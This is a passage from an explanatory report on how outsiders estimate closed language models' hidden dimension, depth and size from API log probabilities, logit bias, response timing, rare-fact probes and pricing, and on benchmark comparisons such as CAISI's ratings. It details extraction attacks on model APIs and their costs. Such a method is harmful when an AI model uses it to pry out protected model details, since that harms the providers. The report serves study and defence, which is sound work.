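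The first restrictions increased the number of requests the method needed but didn't block it. A tester with logit bias but no log probabilities can still search for the bias at which a token becomes the model's top-ranked output. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the most precise version of this search took 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 when both features were available. Removing logit bias altogether would block this search too, and Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial providers have now done so.

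A developer could also disguise the model instead of changing the API. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding extra columns to *W* and feeding them random noise, at a level too low to affect the model's predictions much. An outsider's measurement is therefore less trustworthy if the developer expected someone to make it.

Log probabilities can reveal other details without logit bias. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how to identify the number format of a model's scores from only 20 log probabilities returned by one request. A low-precision format can represent relatively few values, and the softmax shifts all the scores by the same amount. The tester searches for a shift that turns all 20 log probabilities into values the format allows. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1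 used a 16-bit one. This gives a competitor a small clue about how OpenAI runs its models, although a developer may store the weights in a different format.

### Working from one log probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision, a method for APIs that report only the log probability of the token the model sampled. The tester can't request the log probability of a chosen token and has to repeat the prompt until the model samples it.

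To compare prompts, the tester needs the log probabilities of the same tokens after each one. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set, which must contain more than *d* tokens. Ordinary prompts are unsuitable because a few continuations take nearly all the probability. Short strings of random characters from many writing systems work better because they spread the probability over more tokens. In one example, the 100 most probable tokens after such a string held 68% of the probability, which fell to 14% when the temperature was raised to 2. After a more predictable prompt, the top 100 held 95%, which fell to 34% at temperature 2.

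A simplified calculation shows why the method needs so many requests. If the model drew uniformly from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, and the tester repeated each of *D* prompts *N* times, the expected size of the common set would be

V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^N]^D

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a given token appears at least once in *N* draws. It is raised to the power *D* because the token must appear for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 20,000 prompts, the tester needs about 875,000 repetitions of each prompt to expect 4,096 tokens that appear at least once for every prompt. Real models draw tokens less evenly, so they require more repetitions. NightVision partly compensates by discarding the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until the table is complete. Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 prompts and up to a million repetitions of each.

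NightVision next estimates the rank of that table. Carlini and colleagues had seen a sharp drop in the singular values, but NightVision's table is noisier and the values decline smoothly. NightVision therefore applies the arctangent function to the eigenvalues of *YY*ᵀ, where *Y* is the table. These eigenvalues are the squares of the table's singular values, and the function flattens the largest of them, which makes the bend in the curve easier to find. NightVision then selects a range around the bend, takes the point of greatest curvature within it, and rounds up to a multiple of 128, because developers usually choose such multiples.

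For OLMo 3 7B, the range was 3,585 to 4,730, and the estimate was close to the true dimension of 4,096. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same dimension, the range was only 1,655 to 3,077, even with a million repetitions of each prompt. The estimate was too low because the common set had not yet captured enough of the model's variation. An outsider who didn't know the true dimension might not realise this.

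Across 32 open-weight models, the average error in the estimated hidden dimension was 23%. Four estimates were exact and 12 were within 10%. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, while the worst errors on conventional models ranged from 49% to 64%. For comparison, the 2024 method was off by at most one on five of six open models, and OpenAI confirmed all five of the method's results for commercial models.

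### Estimating depth and size from response times

The hidden dimension does not reveal how many layers a model has, so NightVision also measures the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. The model has to process the whole prompt in that time. In each layer, it compares every token in the prompt with the others, and the work for each comparison grows with the hidden dimension. For long prompts this work dominates, giving

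T ≈ β L ℓ² d + α

Here *T* is the time, *L* is the number of layers, and ℓ is the prompt length in tokens. The constants α and β depend on the hardware and software, and the tester estimates them by timing models whose designs are public.

Suppose a reference model has 32 layers, and an unknown model with the same hidden dimension runs on the same hardware. If the unknown model's response time rises 1.5 times as fast with ℓ², it should have 48 layers. But the measurement gives the product of the layer count *L* and the hidden dimension *d*, so the layer estimate depends on knowing *d*. If the true dimension were 4,096 and the tester had estimated 3,072, the same timings would imply 64 layers.

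Ellis and colleagues then estimate the total number of weights, *P*. For a design like Llama 3 8B's, their formula comes to approximately

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

The first term covers the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and the second covers the layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the formula gives 8.03 billion weights, which is correct. It gives only 3.2 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion weights but uses about 3.4 billion for each token. Ellis and colleagues took the proportions of each model's layers from a registry of known designs when they could, but a tester studying a closed model would have to guess them.

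For models with at least 3 billion weights, the timing method's estimates of depth and total weights each had an average error of about 53%, assuming the tester already knows the hidden dimension. Errors were much lower for some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, at 16% for depth and 14% for weights. For models with fewer than 3 billion weights, errors were often over 100%, probably because processing the prompt took up less of the total time.

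When Ellis and colleagues used their own estimates of the hidden dimension instead, the average errors were about 40% for the dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for total weights. These averages cover models with 4 billion to 30 billion weights, apparently a somewhat different group, which may be why the depth estimates look better. With a 65% error, a model with 100 billion weights could appear to have 35 billion or 165 billion. Estimates this rough might distinguish a very small model from a very large one, but a competitor would not learn much from them about a rival's running costs.

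### The cost of a measurement

Ellis and colleagues say that NightVision needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens for models with billions of weights. At a flat price of $3.48 per million tokens, that would cost about $700,000. But services charge different prices for input and output, and nearly all of NightVision's tokens are input. Each request uses about 40 tokens, of which an average of 31 are the system prompt, a few are the random characters and one is the reply.

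The minimum budget therefore allows about 5 billion requests, totaling 195 billion input tokens and 5 billion output tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The table applies these prices to the minimum budget, the median budget that Ellis and colleagues report, and the largest they tried. The last column assumes 15,000 requests a minute, the highest limit OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra.

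| Tokens | Requests | Cost on GPT-6 Luna | Cost on GPT-6 Sol | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5 billion | $22,000 | $440,000 | 231 days |
| 400 billion | 10 billion | $44,000 | $880,000 | 463 days |
| 800 billion | 20 billion | $88,000 | $1.76 million | 926 days |

Leaving out the system prompt would save a lot of money. If each request had eight input tokens and one output token, 5 billion requests to GPT-6 Sol would cost about $130,000. The test would take just as long, because the tester would still have to send the same number of requests. Using several accounts would be faster, but a provider could easily notice billions of requests of random characters.

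The model may also change before the tester finishes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints by sending a single letter every hour and comparing the average log probabilities of the first token in the reply. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and a year of monitoring costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. At several providers, they found roughly one or two likely changes per endpoint per year. A tester could use their method to notice a change during a long NightVision run, but might then have to start again.

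### What leading services still expose

*Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI's and Google's APIs as offering up to 20 log probabilities per token. However, GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3.X models return none, so the first half of NightVision cannot work on them.

Some less powerful models are still exposed. Users on OpenAI's forum found in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the log probability of the sampled token. Most of these models gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives, so users had almost exactly the access NightVision was designed for. Based on OpenAI's guidance, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also appear to return log probabilities when reasoning is off. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers,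 returned log probabilities. These included every xAI model available there.

Ellis and colleagues did not test NightVision on any closed commercial service. They ran all the models themselves, each on a single graphics processor. A commercial service spreads requests over many processors and handles different customers' requests together, which makes log probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues saw this variation over two weeks with GPT-4.1. NightVision already has trouble finding the bend in its curve, and this noise would make that harder.

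Timings are available for every model, but they are difficult to interpret on a commercial service. GPT-6 Astra's first visible token arrives only after its hidden reasoning. Services also save the results of processing repeated prompts, which shortens the delay. The tester does not know what hardware the service uses, either. Ellis and colleagues got similar errors on two types of Nvidia processor, but only after timing other models on the second type to correct for the difference. OpenAI has offered GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that runs up to 14 times faster than standard. If prompt processing were only seven times faster, a tester who assumed standard hardware would estimate one-seventh of the true depth.

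Ellis and colleagues conclude that providers would have to hide timing as well as log probabilities to keep their designs secret, but they do not estimate how much delay this would add. Making every request take equally long would greatly slow short requests, which would have to take as long as the longest ones. When the ℓ² term dominates, a prompt ten times as long takes about 100 times as long to process. Random delays would add less waiting but would be less effective. If the delays had a standard deviation of one second, averaging 100 requests would reduce the uncertainty to a tenth of a second, and averaging 10,000 would reduce it to a hundredth. That many repetitions are practical for a tester, since NightVision's timing measurements need only about 10 million tokens, but ordinary customers would face the delay on every request.

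## Can a model's size be estimated from what it knows?

The methods for inferring architecture need log probabilities or response times, and even with both, Ellis and colleagues misjudged the total number of weights by more than half on average. A tester who has only text can estimate size by asking about obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimated the sizes of 97 closed models this way.

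### Why rare facts take up space

A model can't work out the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810) the way it can work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem. If it reliably gives the right year, training must have stored that year in its weights. A founding date between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, so storing one takes log₂(500) ≈ 9 bits, whatever the model's design.

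A model that recalls a great many rare facts can't be very small, because each weight can store only a limited amount of information. *Physics of Language Models* describes experiments with controlled sets of facts, in which models stored at most 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 1 billion weights can store about 220 million founding dates, and fewer if it also has to store which town each date belongs to. Li cites other research that puts the limit at about 3.6 bits per weight.

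Nobody can count all the facts in a model, so Li measured how many of a fixed set of questions a model answers correctly and compared its score with the scores of models whose sizes are public.

### From a score to a size

Li's 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of 200. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest of six reference models that answers it correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

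| Tier | Reference model | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion weights) | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
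| 7 | None answers correctly | The country that contains Tadekho Hill |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of its suggestions were easy, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists. The questions about computer scientists ask for a researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or colleague connected with their work, so that a model can't get full marks by guessing a popular field. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks the answers. Li later removed 89 questions as ambiguous or wrong, which left 1,311.

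A model's accuracy, *A*, is the average of its scores in the seven tiers. Li ran the test on 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and fitted a straight line:

A = α log₁₀(N) + β

Here *N* is the number of weights in billions, α is about 0.159 and β is about 0.242. A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 15.9 percentage points. To estimate an unknown size, the tester turns the formula round:

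N = 10^((A − β) / α)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. In the formula, (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 is about 3.67, and 10^3.67 is about 4,700, so the model's estimated size is about 4,700 billion (4.7 trillion) weights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which gives an estimate of about 236 billion.

The line fits well, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). But estimating size from accuracy magnifies small differences, and one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the estimate by about 16%. To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of models and a factor of three for 86%. Li's 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 74 to 753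 billion for Claude Opus 4.8.

These intervals are probably too narrow for closed models. Li excluded open models that refused too often or that later training had damaged, and an outsider can't tell whether a closed model has the same problems. The largest model used to fit the line has 1.6 trillion weights, so the GPT-5.5 estimate extends the line to nearly three times that size. Some individual errors are also very large. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights, but the formula gives 1.5 trillion. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, it gives 2.2 trillion with reasoning on and 181 billion with reasoning off.

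The test has one advantage over timing for mixture-of-experts models. Response time mostly reflects the weights used for each token, but facts can be stored in any of the model's weights. Among 41 such models, total size explained 67% of the variation in accuracy and active size explained 41%.

### Refusals and scoring

Li does not believe that Claude Opus 4.8 is as small as its score implies. With reasoning off, the formula gives about 892 billion weights for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later versions declining to answer more often. Mostly, the model answers that it doesn't know, as the questions about researchers explicitly invite it to do, rather than refusing a dangerous request. Such an answer scores zero, the same as a wrong one, so a model that gives it misses points it could have gained by guessing from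 partial knowledge.

Two earlier Claude models show how large this effect could be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85% and scored 51.1%. Under the formula, these scores correspond to a drop from 1.1 trillion weights to 49 billion. A change in willingness to guess is a much more plausible explanation than a smaller model, but Li acknowledges that the earlier model's answers do not prove that the later one still holds the same facts. Size estimates for cautious models are therefore best treated as lower bounds.

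A tester could instead deduct points for wrong answers, so that guessing no longer pays. Li tried several penalties, refitting the line each time:

| Deduction for a wrong answer | R² | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 5.3 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 538 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 5.2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 916 billion |
| 1 | 0.934 | 5.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
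| 2 | 0.920 | 5.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

GPT-4.1 appears to be four times the size of Claude Opus 4.7 with no penalty, but slightly smaller with the largest penalty. The fit to the open models is about equally good in every row, so it can't show which estimate is right.

A tester who penalizes wrong answers also has to decide whether a tier's score can fall below zero. Small models guess wrongly on most hard questions, so setting negative scores to zero raises their scores, which flattens the line and inflates the estimates for the largest models. With a deduction of 1, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.9 trillion weights if negative scores are set to zero and 1.5 trillion if they aren't.

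This choice badly affected the first version of Li's paper, which estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion weights. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that Li's code set negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they presented as evidence that the method was unreliable, not as a better estimate. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

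Li's revised version has no penalty, which removes both choices and makes the result harder to tune, but doesn't make it correct. When Li applied the no-penalty rule to the first version's data, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 7.6 trillion parameters, compared with 4.7 trillion in the revised version.

### Disclosed sizes and a second memory test

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has provided a partial check on Li's method. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, he told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion weights, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for each of the older models. Li's estimates are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, too low by a factor of about 1.5. This is a good result for such a rough method, but the intervals run from about 0.6 to 6.5 trillion, wide enough that a miss was unlikely. Li's estimates also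 weren't blind predictions, because Musk spoke before the paper appeared.

The method looks less accurate for GPT-4. Li's results list the model at 1.8 trillion weights, a widely used figure that OpenAI has not published. Its score of 68.6% implies only about 620 billion, though the supposed true size is still just inside the interval.

Li's method also assumes that developers train on similar text. If a company left obscure web pages out of its training data, its model would know fewer rare facts and appear smaller. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tries to avoid this problem by using texts that nearly every developer's training data contains many times over, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The tester gives the model a fragment and checks whether it predicts the next word. For a text of *n* tokens, t_1 to t_n, and fragments of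 length *l*, the accuracy of model *M* is

accuracy = (1 / (n − l)) · Σ_i 1[M(t_(i−l), …, t_(i−1)) = t_i]

where *i* runs from *l* + 1 to *n*. The tester repeats this for many texts and fragment lengths, then combines the results into a single index, *z*, weighted to separate the models as widely as possible. Nikolić found that size grows roughly exponentially with *z*, with an R² of 0.95 on 19 conventional open-weight models. A second test compares two models directly to decide which is larger, with precision and recall of about 90%.

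Nikolić uses these results only to set a minimum size, and the minimum held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the trial. This is a safer claim than Li's, but a model could be far larger than its minimum. Nikolić also assumes that the developer is not trying to distort the signal.

### Shared wrong answers

Li's questions can also help show whether two models have a common ancestor. Right answers are weak evidence, because any large model may have learned them. But if two models both say that an obscure museum opened in the same wrong year, they may have inherited the error. Li takes the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6 and calculates

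similarity = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions both models answer wrongly)

Questions that either model declines don't count. For pairs from different companies with at least ten shared failures, the median score is zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro score 0.56. Li treats a score of 0.30 or more, together with a large overlap in right answers, as a sign of the same underlying weights. Scores between 0.10 and 0.30 suggest further training from a common ancestor, or distillation, and lower scores suggest separate training.

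Independent evidence supports the idea that such errors are stable. Fang and colleagues found that models repeated their own recorded answers to questions at the edge of their knowledge 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time. These figures include both correct and wrong answers.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions they both failed. Anthropic describes 4.1 as an update made through further training, so the overlap probably reflects a real relationship between them. Yet with reasoning on, their scores give size estimates of about 209 billion and 847 billion weights. If the models are the same size, at least one of those estimates is wrong by a factor of two or more.

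Low similarity is harder to interpret because the samples are small. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 shared none of their 15 joint failures, which Li reads as a sign of separate training. But even if related models shared 18% of their errors, they would have a 5% chance of sharing none of 15.

High similarity between different companies' models can be misleading too. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared eight wrong answers out of 21, and Li does not rule out an innocent explanation. Llama 3.1 70B resembles several companies' models, probably because many developers used it to generate training text. Sturb and LawrenceC add that the marking system favours Claude's habit of citing evidence, which could distort comparisons between companies. They expect comparisons between one company's models to be less distorted, since related models tend to answer in the same style.

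### Size from price and speed

A model's size can also be estimated from its price and speed. To produce each token, the service's processors must read the weights in use from memory, so a larger model generally runs more slowly and costs more. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used this relationship to estimate the sizes of two leading models of the time.

Erdil started from GPT-4, assuming it had 1.8 trillion weights. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, while the newer GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150 tokens a second. Erdil then modelled the speed and cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 processors, at $3 an hour each. After allowing for a profit margin, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost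 $15 per million output tokens, so Erdil estimated its size at about 400 billion weights. Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

That warning covers only part of the uncertainty, since the whole calculation depends on an unconfirmed size for GPT-4 and on guesses about hardware and profit. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the high price and slow speed of Claude Opus 4 to a shortage of suitable processors. If that is right, later versions could have become cheaper without becoming smaller.

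Companies also set prices differently. Epoch AI, the research group that published Erdil's article, notes that OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests longer than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. In the group's tests, response times for the two GPT-5.6 models rose increasingly steeply as prompts grew, while those for the Claude models followed a very different pattern. A formula that works for one company's service may therefore fail for another's.

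The two approaches have different sources of error, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either estimate alone. GPT-4o scored 65.4% on Li's questions, which implies about 390 billion weights, with an interval from 122 billion to 1.2 trillion. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion falls within that interval. Together, the two estimates make it unlikely that GPT-4o was as large as GPT-4 supposedly was, though both could still be wrong by a factor of two.

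### What size says about ability

Even a model's exact size would be a poor guide to what it can do. A 2024 study proposed a "Densing Law", under which the ability a developer can fit into a given number of weights doubles roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, a model with about one-eleventh as many weights could match the scores of one released a year earlier.

Li tested whether the same was true of rare facts by adding release dates to the analysis of 100 open-weight models. If the Densing Law applied, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the first version's analysis with controls for company and model family, and the finding held. They point out that it doesn't refute the Densing Law, which was never meant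 to cover factual recall. They also have doubts about that law's statistics.

Published test scores show the same contrast without relying on the Densing Law. Li compared them with the sizes of open-weight models:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Variation explained by size | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 71% | 0.58 points |
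| MMLU-Pro | Harder knowledge and reasoning | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 52% | 1.99 points |

At nearly two points a month, a model of unchanged size would gain about 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year. The scores come from the developers, and the SimpleQA row covers only ten models, but the difference between factual recall and reasoning is large.

Better training explains part of this. Developers now train small models on more text and use distillation to pass on the abilities of larger ones. According to Erdil, by late 2024 Llama 3.3 70B outperformed the original GPT-4 on a range of tests with perhaps one twenty-fifth as many weights. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills fell by a factor of five to ten each year, so a low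 price does not indicate that a new model is weak.

A model can also improve without storing more facts, by spending longer on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro does this, but it scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 on Li's questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% on them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations older, scored 62.2%. The formula therefore gives the two almost the same estimated size, even though Opus 4.8 is much better at writing software.

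Writing software and finding security flaws depend largely on reasoning and tool use, which developers have learned to fit into fewer weights, so a competitor or government that wants to know how well a model does these tasks has to test it directly. Size is more useful for estimating the hardware needed to run a stolen copy. At one byte per weight, a model with 4.7 trillion weights would need 4.7 terabytes of memory for the weights alone, though Li's interval for GPT-5.5 corresponds to anywhere from 1.5 to 15.1 terabytes.

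## How well do outside tests measure a rival's capabilities?

Testers measure a model's ability directly by giving it benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. A company can run benchmarks on any model it can reach through an API. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, runs them on leading Chinese models and publishes the results. Its evaluations show what outside testing can do under good conditions, because most of these models are open-weight, so CAISI can run them on its own servers.

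### Turning many results into one estimate

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a score of 80% on one may take less ability than 40% on another. To combine them, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, which researchers first developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task at the same time. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

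p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p_ij / (1 − p_ij) = e^(θ_i − δ_j)

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce a table of successes and failures. For its May 2026 estimates, the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A model doesn't have to attempt every task, because its results on some tasks help predict its results on the others. CAISI used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from a sample of the tasks.

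CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. For two models with ratings R_A and R_B,

odds for A / odds for B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 at 800, a difference of 460 points. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds should be about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a task V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the odds ratio is probably between about 11 and 18.

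A 14-to-1 advantage in odds makes less difference to whole-benchmark scores than it might suggest. If V4 solved a benchmark's three tasks 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, it would average 50%. GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on each task, would solve them about 99.6%, 93% and 43% of the time, for an average of 79%. The easy task adds little to the gap because V4 already solves it 95% of the time.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

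CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held-out tests, whose questions are not public, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
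| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
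| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall rating | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading US models. It was still the most capable Chinese model the agency had tested. If US models gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month, V4's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress, so sampling error alone would not change the eight-month estimate much.

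V4 was also cheap to run. CAISI compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model with a similar rating of 749. V4 cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

CAISI ran V4 on rented processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. Because CAISI had the weights, it could be sure which model was answering and could keep its questions private. A tester who uses a developer's API has to send the questions to the developer or its cloud partner. CAISI calls the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them.

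### One rating for an uneven model

V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and trailed it by one percentage point on a fifth. Its overall rating was still 199 points lower, because it did much worse on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. Equal weighting is reasonable, but a tester who gave mathematics more weight would have put V4 much closer to the leaders.

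The mathematics tests could hardly separate the models. OTIS-AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the scores of V4 and GPT-5.5 differed by about one. GPQA Diamond has also become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, removed it from its main index in September because the best models were already scoring near the maximum.

Chinese models had shown the same uneven pattern before. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, soon after its release in November 2025:

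| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model of its time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits most of the results, but less so CVE-Bench, where the newer model scored nearly 14 points higher. A mathematics tutoring company could reasonably have considered Kimi K2 Thinking equal to GPT-5, while a government worried about cyberattacks would have considered it well behind. The item response formula gives each model only one ability value, so it cannot represent both conclusions. CAISI says it chose this simple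 version partly because the formula predicts results well, and CAISI now publishes a separate cybersecurity rating.

The estimated lag can also change when the tests do. In July 2026, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they shared, and GLM-5.2 led by seven points on the eighth, a cybersecurity test. Yet CAISI had matched V4 with GPT-5, from August 2025, and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from that December. Some of that four-month difference may be real, since GLM-5.2 was better at cybersecurity. But CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, and added a new cybersecurity benchmark. The two reports do not show how much each change contributed.

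*Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues more broadly that one fixed set of benchmarks cannot measure the gap over several years, since tests that separated the best models in 2023 no longer do so. It instead compares models era by era, using the benchmarks that mattered at the time. CAISI's method addresses part of this objection by including older benchmarks and using models tested on both old and new ones to link the two. But this link is reliable only if both kinds of test measure the same ability. A model's skill at multiple-choice science questions may not predict how well it can work for hours on a piece of software.

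### Memorised questions and favourable tests

A model may do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, since popular benchmarks spread across the web, or a developer may train on the questions deliberately. A developer can also make a model look stronger by reporting only the tests on which it does well, even if every published score is accurate.

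DeepSeek's technical report rated V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and found that V4 lagged by eight months. CAISI reproduced the one DeepSeek score it checked, so the main disagreement was over which tests to use. V4 did worst on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report.

Z.ai made a similar claim about GLM-5.2, which it placed between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding at the time. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

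Comparisons of public and private tests suggest that this is a general problem. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models widened from 3 points to 12.

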